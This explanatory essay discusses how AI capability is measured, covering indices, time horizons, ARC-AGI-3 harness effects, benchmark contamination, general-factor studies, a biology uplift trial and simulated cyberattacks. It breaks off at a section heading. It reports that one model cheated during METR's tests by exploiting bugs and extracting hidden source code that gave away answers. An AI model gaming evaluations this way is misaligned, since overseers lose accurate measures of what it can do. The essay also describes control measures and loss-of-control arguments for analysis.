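Values on the index are less precise than they look. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, which is about a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A model's value can also shift when Epoch AI adds results for other models. A higher value doesn't guarantee a higher score on every test. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an index of 146 solved 10 percent of the FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5 mini, with an index of 142, solved 19 percent. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can cleanly capture a model's abilities, and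 they used one mainly for simplicity.

### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Hours of human work are easier to picture than points on an index. The measure comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

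The calculation resembles Epoch AI's, with human working time in place of difficulty. The testers record how often the model succeeds at tasks of each length, fit an S-shaped curve to the results, and find the length at which the curve passes 50 or 80 percent. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at four-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long:

| Time a person needs | Odds that the model succeeds | Chance of success |
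|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50 percent horizon of four hours and an 80 percent horizon of one hour. If the curve holds that far, the model would be right 99 times out of 100 only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less. A model that headlines call a "four-hour" model can therefore fail often at much shorter tasks. It may also finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, so the label doesn't describe how long the model works.

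Time has a true zero, so one model's horizon can be twice another's, but that doesn't mean the model is twice as able. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress on the index looks like exponential growth in hours. The same ambiguity arose with Chalmers's machines, whose scores doubled on one scale and rose by one on another. Human working time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty for a machine, since a computer can instantly add up ten thousand numbers that would take a person all day.

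When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task doesn't allow. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its 50 percent horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

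| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer reported that the model was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos under the usual rule, which doesn't count cheating as success. If cheating had counted, the model would have been far ahead of both.

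Each way of handling cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although finding flaws in software is a real skill and sometimes a dangerous one. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

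METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well be right, but the test was supposed to provide evidence that didn't come from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reported that this didn't change its conclusions.

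### Learning the rules of a new game

A model can score well on coding tasks because it has practiced on millions of similar ones. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to avoid this by testing models on rules they haven't seen before, in keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then win.

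ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with this baseline, so it can't do well just by trying everything. People can solve all the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

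GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The score puzzled OpenAI, its developer, because by the company's account the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that gives a model its task, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see a record of its earlier moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

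OpenAI used the same model but changed two settings so that it kept its reasoning and summarized old material. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its own Standard harness, which is the same for every company, and with a Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for it. The model's reasoning effort setting controls how much it thinks before it acts.

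| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. News outlets compared Astra's 99.9 percent in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent in the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. That is still a very large improvement, and ARC Prize called it a step change.

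Which harness is better depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win with the minimal harness, and using the same harness for everyone makes companies easier to compare. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings people use in practice. There is good reason to prefer OpenAI's approach when judging how dangerous a model could be, because someone trying to misuse it would not choose a harness that made it forget its plans.

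With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to stay more efficient than machines even after machines learned to win. In another harness, where Astra could write and run code, it built tools for each game, such as a program to solve mazes. ARC Prize credits those results jointly to the model and its tools, since the people it tested had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

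### Saturated, leaked and faulty tests

A benchmark is saturated when models score too high for their scores to distinguish them. In Epoch AI's formula, a model whose ability is 5 above a benchmark's difficulty should score 99.3 percent, and one that is 7 above should score 99.9 percent. On a test of 100 problems, this large difference in ability amounts to less than one problem. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks, such as the top tier of FrontierMath, were well beyond the best models. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98 percent on that tier. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the curve, where a weak model and a very weak one both score zero.

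Contamination occurs when a model has seen the problems, or close copies of them, during training. The vocabulary test in the earlier example would be useless if someone had handed out the answers the night before. Models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. This can happen even if developers act in good faith, because copies of popular benchmarks spread across the internet. Developers also choose methods that raise their scores on popular benchmarks, much as a teacher may teach to the test.

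Some benchmarks also contain errors. If a test's answer key were wrong for 10 of its 100 problems, a model that solved every problem correctly would score 90 percent. A model that scored 96 percent would have matched at least six of the key's wrong answers, which would suggest that it had seen the key. The highest scores could then go to the models that had memorized the most of the test.

Both problems have affected well-known benchmarks. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, and found tests that rejected correct solutions and signs that models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI also had to correct FrontierMath. Astra's score of 98 percent is on the second version, so it isn't directly comparable with scores on the first.

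Test makers can keep some problems secret to limit contamination and replace old problems with harder ones to limit saturation. But scores from before and after a replacement aren't directly comparable, so tracking progress over several years requires a method like Epoch AI's, which combines scores from different tests into one index. If some of the tests are faulty or contaminated, their errors carry over into the index.

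### What a higher score is evidence for

A model's score can change even when the model doesn't. The company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index and revises the tests from time to time, so scores from different editions can't be compared. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the company published on September 3, reported a score of 61 for Astra. By the middle of November, the same model's score was about 57, judging by the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although Astra hadn't become less able.

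On the November scale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first and GPT-6.2 Astra second at about 62, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Such rankings depend on how much each test counts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores for models from two of these companies on a coding benchmark and a benchmark of business tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on coding (65.5 to 61.2 percent) but lower on business tasks (41.4 to 53.9 percent). Gemini is ahead if the two benchmarks count equally, but Astra is ahead if coding counts for more than about three-quarters of the total. Rankings based on Υ also depend on its weights.

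Progress can look just as different from one measure to another. On the September edition of the Intelligence Index, Astra was level with GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent with the same harness. Depending on which benchmark someone looked at, OpenAI's models seemed either to have stopped improving or to have improved enormously.

Companies' own comparisons need even closer scrutiny, because the scores may not cover the same tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of professional work. But IBTimes UK noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. If Fable averaged 50 percent on its 113 tasks, its average across all 122 could have been up to 3.7 points higher or lower, depending on its results on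 the other nine. Astra's lead could then have been anywhere from about 2 to 9 points.

Suppose a test has none of these flaws. A model scores 40 percent on a set of secret, error-free problems, and its successor scores 60 percent with the same harness and number of attempts. The test is also long enough to rule out luck. We can then conclude that the successor is better at problems of that kind under those conditions, but not that it is 50 percent more intelligent.

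To conclude that the successor is better at mathematics in general, we would need to know that the test measures mathematical ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two standards from psychology. Scores on different mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A model that improved on only one mathematics benchmark would be more likely to have learned that particular test.

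A claim about general intelligence needs evidence from a much wider range of tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day look back on it as the model that brought AGI. ARC Prize did not make that claim. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it pointed out that its games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of what people have to learn.

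In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced another test of learning, EBR-bench, and reported that AI systems struggled with it. The benchmark uses a complex board game to test whether they learn from experience. Astra came out two months later, so this result doesn't contradict its success on ARC-AGI-3. But anyone who takes that success as a sign that Astra is good at learning in general should expect it to do well at the board game too, and should reconsider if it doesn't.

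## Whether the abilities of AI systems form one general ability

Anyone who expects Astra to do well at a new board game because it did well at ARC Prize's games assumes that its abilities are linked. Much of the dispute over AI risk depends on the same assumption. If models that improve at programming also tend to improve at biology, persuasion and planning, a single score can indicate many dangers, including some that nobody has thought to test for. If each ability improves independently, that score could rise while a dangerous ability stays the same, and "more intelligent" might not refer to any single property. Chalmers's argument that an explosion in G would lead to an explosion in H also needs a link of this kind.

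### One large factor

Researchers have looked for a link between abilities by treating AI models like people taking a series of mental tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran a factor analysis of 29 language models' scores on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word of a text, together accounted for 82 percent of the variation in scores. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, so the abilities did not always rise together. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models, but a second method found much the same three factors.

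Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cut a list of 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-copies, then compared the remaining models' scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for components, which are weighted sums of test scores chosen to capture as much of the variation in those scores as possible. The first three captured about 97 percent of it. Ruan and colleagues also predicted, from the results of weaker models alone, how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a series of actions, which suggests that the components do more than summarize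 old scores.

In 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, all found a dominant factor or component again:

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
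| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Among people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in test scores. These percentages mostly reflect the average correlation between the tests, so a higher figure for AI models doesn't show that they have more general intelligence than people do. If every pair of 12 tests correlates at 0.73, the first component's share is (1 + 11 × 0.73) / 12, or 75 percent. The correlations can be high for mundane reasons. Ilić and Gignac point out that a typical test in their study had about 300 questions, so luck played little part, and that models don't get tired. Their tests were also rather alike. None involved spatial reasoning, and two were school history exams that correlated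 at 0.97.

### Six models and two tests

A strong factor can also mislead when a study mixes weak models with strong ones. Suppose six models take two tests:

| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 28 |
| 3 | 50 | 52 |
| 4 | 80 | 90 |
| 5 | 85 | 85 |
| 6 | 90 | 80 |

Across all six systems, the correlation between the two tests is 0.98, and a single component accounts for 99 percent of the variation in scores. Among the best three, the correlation is −1, because each system's two scores add up to 170. A general score therefore can't help anyone choose between these three or predict which is best at the task that test B measures.

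Epoch AI makes the same point about real benchmarks. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period correlate more strongly. Krakauer tried to correct for this by measuring how far each model's scores were above or below those expected for its release date, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. A similar correction by Zhu reduced the largest factor's share of the variation common to the tests from about 75 to 60 percent. Differences in release date therefore explain part of the general factor, but most of it remains after correction. These corrections may remove too much, since newer models really are more able than old ones.

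Krakauer also looked at separate periods, using four benchmarks. The first component captured 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent in the next six months and 64 percent after that. He takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialized, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling facts. But the last period contains only four models, and if their scores were random, the first component would still capture roughly 60 percent on average. Krakauer acknowledges that this is too few models to confirm the change.

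### Models are not independent people

AI models are much more closely related to one another than the strangers a psychologist might test. Their developers train them on overlapping text from the internet, use similar methods and aim at the same benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many models on public leaderboards are modified, merged or compressed copies of a few originals. Its data cover more than 4,000 models, but this is a little like testing 4,000 people from a few large families. The sample contains less information than its size suggests, and the biggest families have the most influence on the result.

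The models also have scale in common. Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 4,395 models on 19 tasks and found a dominant factor that rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. When Kearns included size as a separate variable, several narrower factors replaced the dominant one, including one for simple counting and parsing and another for problems with many steps. This version also predicted results on tasks he had left out more accurately, with an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on components.

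Kearns's result undermines the idea that the general factor reveals some further ability beyond scale, but his conclusion that the factor is illusory goes too far. If bigger brains made people better at every mental task, brain size would help explain *g* without making it unreal. Knowing the factor's cause even helps in judging danger, because someone who knows that larger models are better at nearly everything has reason to expect the next, larger model to be better at dangerous tasks too.

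### Deep or contingent

If developers train a model on law, medicine and programming because customers want all three, its scores in all three will rise together even if learning one doesn't help with the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" explanation of the general factor. On the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. The two explanations predict almost the same benchmark scores.

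Epoch AI found that the first component captured about half of the variation in its own collection of benchmarks. A second, much smaller component separated models that were good at operating computers but weaker at vision and the hardest mathematics from models with the opposite strengths. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on work that models carry out by themselves, and this apparently didn't make its models outstanding at mathematics. This slightly favors the contingent explanation. But the second component was only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models.

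Zhu hid the results of one benchmark, estimated each model's abilities from the other eleven, and predicted the hidden scores. Three factors did better than one, but the average squared error fell by only about 4 percent of the variation in scores, and with some statistical methods the single factor did better. The usual rules for deciding how many factors a dataset contains gave only one. The structure beyond the first factor therefore improves some predictions but is too weak to show up reliably as separate abilities.

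Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures in a similar way. The best one combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, predictions based on this structure identified which was which about 95 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a general factor alone. A structure with six unrelated factors also reached about 95 percent, but it accounted for the correlations less well.

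After removing the general component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between his five benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of specialization beneath the general factor. Much of this pattern follows from the subtraction itself, because a model's five remaining scores have to add up to almost zero, so a high one must be balanced by low ones. If the five vary equally, their correlations will average −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53). This is some evidence of narrower abilities, although the first of these correlations had almost disappeared among the models of mid-2024.

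The two explanations lead to different warnings. If the deep explanation is right, a company that trains a model only to write software could unintentionally make it better at designing viruses too. If the contingent one is right, dangerous abilities will mostly appear where developers pay for them or where they need the same training as something profitable. Even then, abilities could keep rising together for years, because the companies have the money to train models on almost everything. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But nobody outside a company knows what its models were trained on, so outsiders can't be sure what would be unusual for them.

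### An uneven profile

A model can be good at some tasks and bad at others even when there is a strong general factor. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on language and 5, 10 and 15 on planning. The correlation between the tests is a perfect 1, but all three models are good at language and bad at planning. Correlations depend only on how the models differ from one another, so they don't reveal a weakness that all the models share.

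Real models seem to have such weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems along eight dimensions. The systems differed in overall level but had much the same relative strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest at language, factual memory and understanding social situations, and weakest at planning actions, working out how to use things to reach a goal, and object permanence (understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight).

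In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They measure this with a profile of ten abilities worth 10 points each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities. The ten include mathematics, vision, speed and the storage of long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

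The ten separate scores are more useful than their total, which depends on weighting the abilities equally. A system that was perfect at nine abilities but couldn't store memories would score 90 percent, which sounds close to AGI, but it might be useless for a job that required learning from its mistakes over several weeks. It could still be dangerous in an attack that lasted an hour.

A theory of human abilities may also not fit machines at all. Ilić and Gignac tested whether four of the model's broad abilities appeared in their data, but the calculation gave some negative variances, which are impossible. They found only one broad ability beneath the general factor, a mixture of knowledge and reading. Kearns warns against applying the whole human model to machines because machines, unlike people, can become more able by gaining parameters and can memorize a test by reading the internet.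 Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that they need the model only as a list of what people can do. Such a list can be a fair standard of comparison even if a machine's abilities are organized differently.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2023, separated how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can perform, as Krakauer recounts. In 2026 the company proposed a cognitive framework with ten faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It would compare a system with a broad sample of adults on each faculty, making it harder to overlook a low score in one because of a high score in another.

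### Giving a chatbot an IQ test

After IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged machines to take an IQ test. He proposed that experts write a new set of tests, according to Ilić and Gignac. In the easier version of the challenge, programmers could supply data and methods to suit the questions. In the harder version, the computer would have to organize the information itself, and Detterman would consider a machine truly intelligent only if it passed this version.

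People now routinely give chatbots ordinary IQ tests. In 2025 the journalist Maxim Lott reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on an online Mensa test, but only 116 on a similar unpublished test. About one in 120 people scores 136 or higher, while about one in seven scores at least 116. Some of the difference may be chance, but the model had probably seen the public questions or discussions of them.

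Even a secret test would give an IQ that is hard to interpret. The score would mean the same thing for a machine as for a person only if measurement invariance held, and there are good reasons to think it doesn't. Someone who can repeat a list of twelve digits has an unusually good short-term memory, but a chatbot can repeat a thousand because the list is still in the text it is processing. An adult with a huge vocabulary has usually learned words quickly from few examples, while a model may have read each word a million times.

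IQ tests also leave out abilities that every healthy adult has, because a question that everyone answers correctly can't help rank people. For example, adults don't need to be tested on whether a cup still exists after someone puts it in a cupboard. This understanding, called object permanence, is one of the weakest points in the AI profiles, so a chatbot could score 136 on an IQ test and still lack something that babies learn in their first year.

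### Rating the task instead of the test-taker

The computer scientists Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed a method called ADeLe, which rates each question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. They applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks in 2025.

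Suppose a model usually solves problems that need level 2 reasoning, solves half of those at level 3 and fails most of those at level 4. Its reasoning ability is then 3. If a new task needs level 5 knowledge and level 1 reasoning, we can predict whether the model will succeed by comparing those demands with its knowledge and reasoning abilities. The prediction doesn't depend on which other models are in the study. Adding a hundred weak models could produce a general factor where there was none, as in the example with six models, but it wouldn't change this model's reasoning ability.

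The *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor studies disagree partly because their tests don't cover enough. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that covered most human abilities, and AI may need different tests, just as children and adults do. Demand scales have a similar weakness, because somebody has to choose the 18 scales. A language model also did most of the rating, and it could overlook a demand that is easy for machines and hard for people, or the reverse. Still, the method has an advantage over a general factor for judging danger, because an analyst can rate the steps of a cyberattack and see which ones a particular model is likely to fail.

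### Human-level intelligence in 2026

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection or a human way of thinking. No person is good at everything, and we consider a great chemist generally intelligent even if she can't write a symphony. They therefore think it would be unfair to deny that a machine has general intelligence because of a few gaps.

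ARC Prize's definition gives a different answer, because it requires a machine to learn any skill as efficiently as a person can. The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai suggested in 2024 that language models may show "artificial achievement" more than intelligence, a distinction similar to Chollet's between having a skill and learning it. Memory is another gap, and it seems more serious than being unable to write a symphony. But we don't usually say that people with severe amnesia have lost their general intelligence, even though they can't store new memories.

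The factor studies can't settle this dispute. For psychologists, general intelligence is a pattern of correlations, and Ilić and Gignac note that this pattern appears in people at every level of ability. A group of models could have a strong general factor even if they were all very weak, or no general factor even if they were all brilliant. Krakauer accepts that AI models show general intelligence in this statistical sense but denies that they are heading towards AGI, because he thinks their abilities are spreading out in more directions as they learn to use tools.

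Much of the disagreement is about how capable a system must be to count as generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues could accept every score in Hendrycks's profile of GPT-5 and still call the model generally intelligent, while Hendrycks and colleagues consider it little more than halfway there. Both sides could agree on whether a given model can learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks.

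## Whether test scores show what a system could do in the world

A test score is evidence of capability, which is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. A model that could learn an unfamiliar job would still do no good or harm until it was put to work. Whether it then caused harm would also depend on its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has a choice, on its access to networks, money or laboratories, and on the people and programs that try to stop it.

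Imagine an AI agent that could break into a certain company's network 80 percent of the time if nobody opposed it. It tries to do so in one run out of 1,000. It can reach the network in half of those runs, and the company's defenses fail a quarter of the time. The chance of a break-in is then 0.8 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.25, or one in 10,000 per run, so a developer that runs the agent a million times should expect about 100 break-ins. Making the agent a perfect hacker would raise the chance by only a quarter. If it tried in one run out of 100, the chance would rise tenfold. (When a person misuses a system, the person's intentions take the place of the system's propensity, although the system may refuse to help.)

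This calculation assumes that a more capable agent would have no more access than before and that defenses would work just as well against it. Much of the dispute over AI risk is about whether that is true.

### Power instead of intelligence

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the important quality is power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider modern people already "superintelligent" compared with those ancestors. They regard AI as another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

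Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that powerful machines will have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising, but they would rather keep it from turning into power. An operator can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Organizations also try systems on minor jobs before trusting them with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never be allowed to run a factory.

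In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that a system can't remove such limits by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside the system. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its abilities improve fast. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

The reply is that enough capability can win access and resources. A system that is good at hacking can get into networks without being given access, and one that is good at persuasion can get people to do what it can't do itself. Suppose the agent in the example becomes a perfect hacker, and its skill also gets it to the network in 90 percent of runs and past the defenses three times out of four. A break-in is then nearly seven times as likely as before, even though the agent is no more inclined to try.

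Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders get better tools too. Google, for example, has used language models to find flaws in open-source software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest measuring the balance between attack and defense in each field. That balance would be more informative than an attacker's score alone, but it is much harder to measure because it depends on how thousands of organizations protect themselves.

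### Novices in a biology laboratory

In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which have the same title as the essay, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam but lawyers don't answer exam questions all day. He recommends different evidence for each stage of a technology's spread: benchmarks for what models can do, user surveys and uplift studies (which compare how people perform with and without AI) for the stages in between, and economic indicators for how a society has adapted to them.

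Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe an uplift study, which tested how much AI helped novices with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that usually screen dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Models of this kind were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks.

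Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the group without AI. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where its success rate was 69 percent, compared with 55 percent for the other group. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

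The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people with access to AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that it would have helped them.

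Anyone who relied on a general index or the biology benchmarks would have expected AI to help these novices much more than it did. Propensity doesn't explain the gap, since the participants were trying to succeed and the filters were off. The difficulty was turning a model's knowledge into work that an untrained person could do by hand.

The result is less reassuring than it looks from the headline figures. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group's completion rate would have been 7.8 percent, which would have put it ahead. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and trained biologists might get more out of a model because they can catch its mistakes. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials,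 as someone working in secret would.

### More code than software

A similar gap appears in software, where there is far more data. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity, measured by how often developers saved changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work with a programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

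The increase shrank at each step towards a product that people use. The figures for projects and releases come from MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, and those for app use come from a separate analysis of four large app stores:

| Measure | Change with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Coding activity | Up 180% |
| Projects | Up 50% |
| Releases | Up 30% |
| Total use of apps | No increase |

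Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, where zero would mean that more of one can't make up for any shortage of the other. If we put this estimate into the formula economists usually use for such cases and give the two kinds of effort equal weight, a 180 percent rise in the AI's contribution raises output by about 24 percent when people do no more than before. Even unlimited AI would raise it by only about 26 percent.

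An index of coding ability would therefore have been a good guide to how much code people wrote but a poor guide to how much software they used. If attackers depend on human effort in the same way, better coding tools will help them less than we would expect from the coding scores. But an app succeeds only if people choose to install it, whereas a malicious program doesn't need its victims' approval. Human effort is also less of a bottleneck when an AI system can carry out every step itself.

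### Attacks on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulation to find out whether a model could do that. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

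Tests of separate skills showed much less of a difference. UC Today reports that Mythos solved more than 85 percent of one set of easier hacking problems, about the same as its rivals. Small differences on single steps can add up to large ones over a long attack. If a model has a 95 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps and can't retry, it will complete all of them 19 percent of the time. If the chance is 98 percent per step, that rises to 52 percent.

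The simulation showed that Mythos could now carry out an entire attack. A general index would not have shown this, though it might have indicated that Mythos was more capable than earlier models. The simulation's result soon went out of date. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, that version completed the attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in three of ten. Anthropic had not released a new model in the meantime, so a warning based on the model's name and first score would have been too mild.

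These tests measure capability alone. AISI told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and provided no active defenders. It also didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Persuading people

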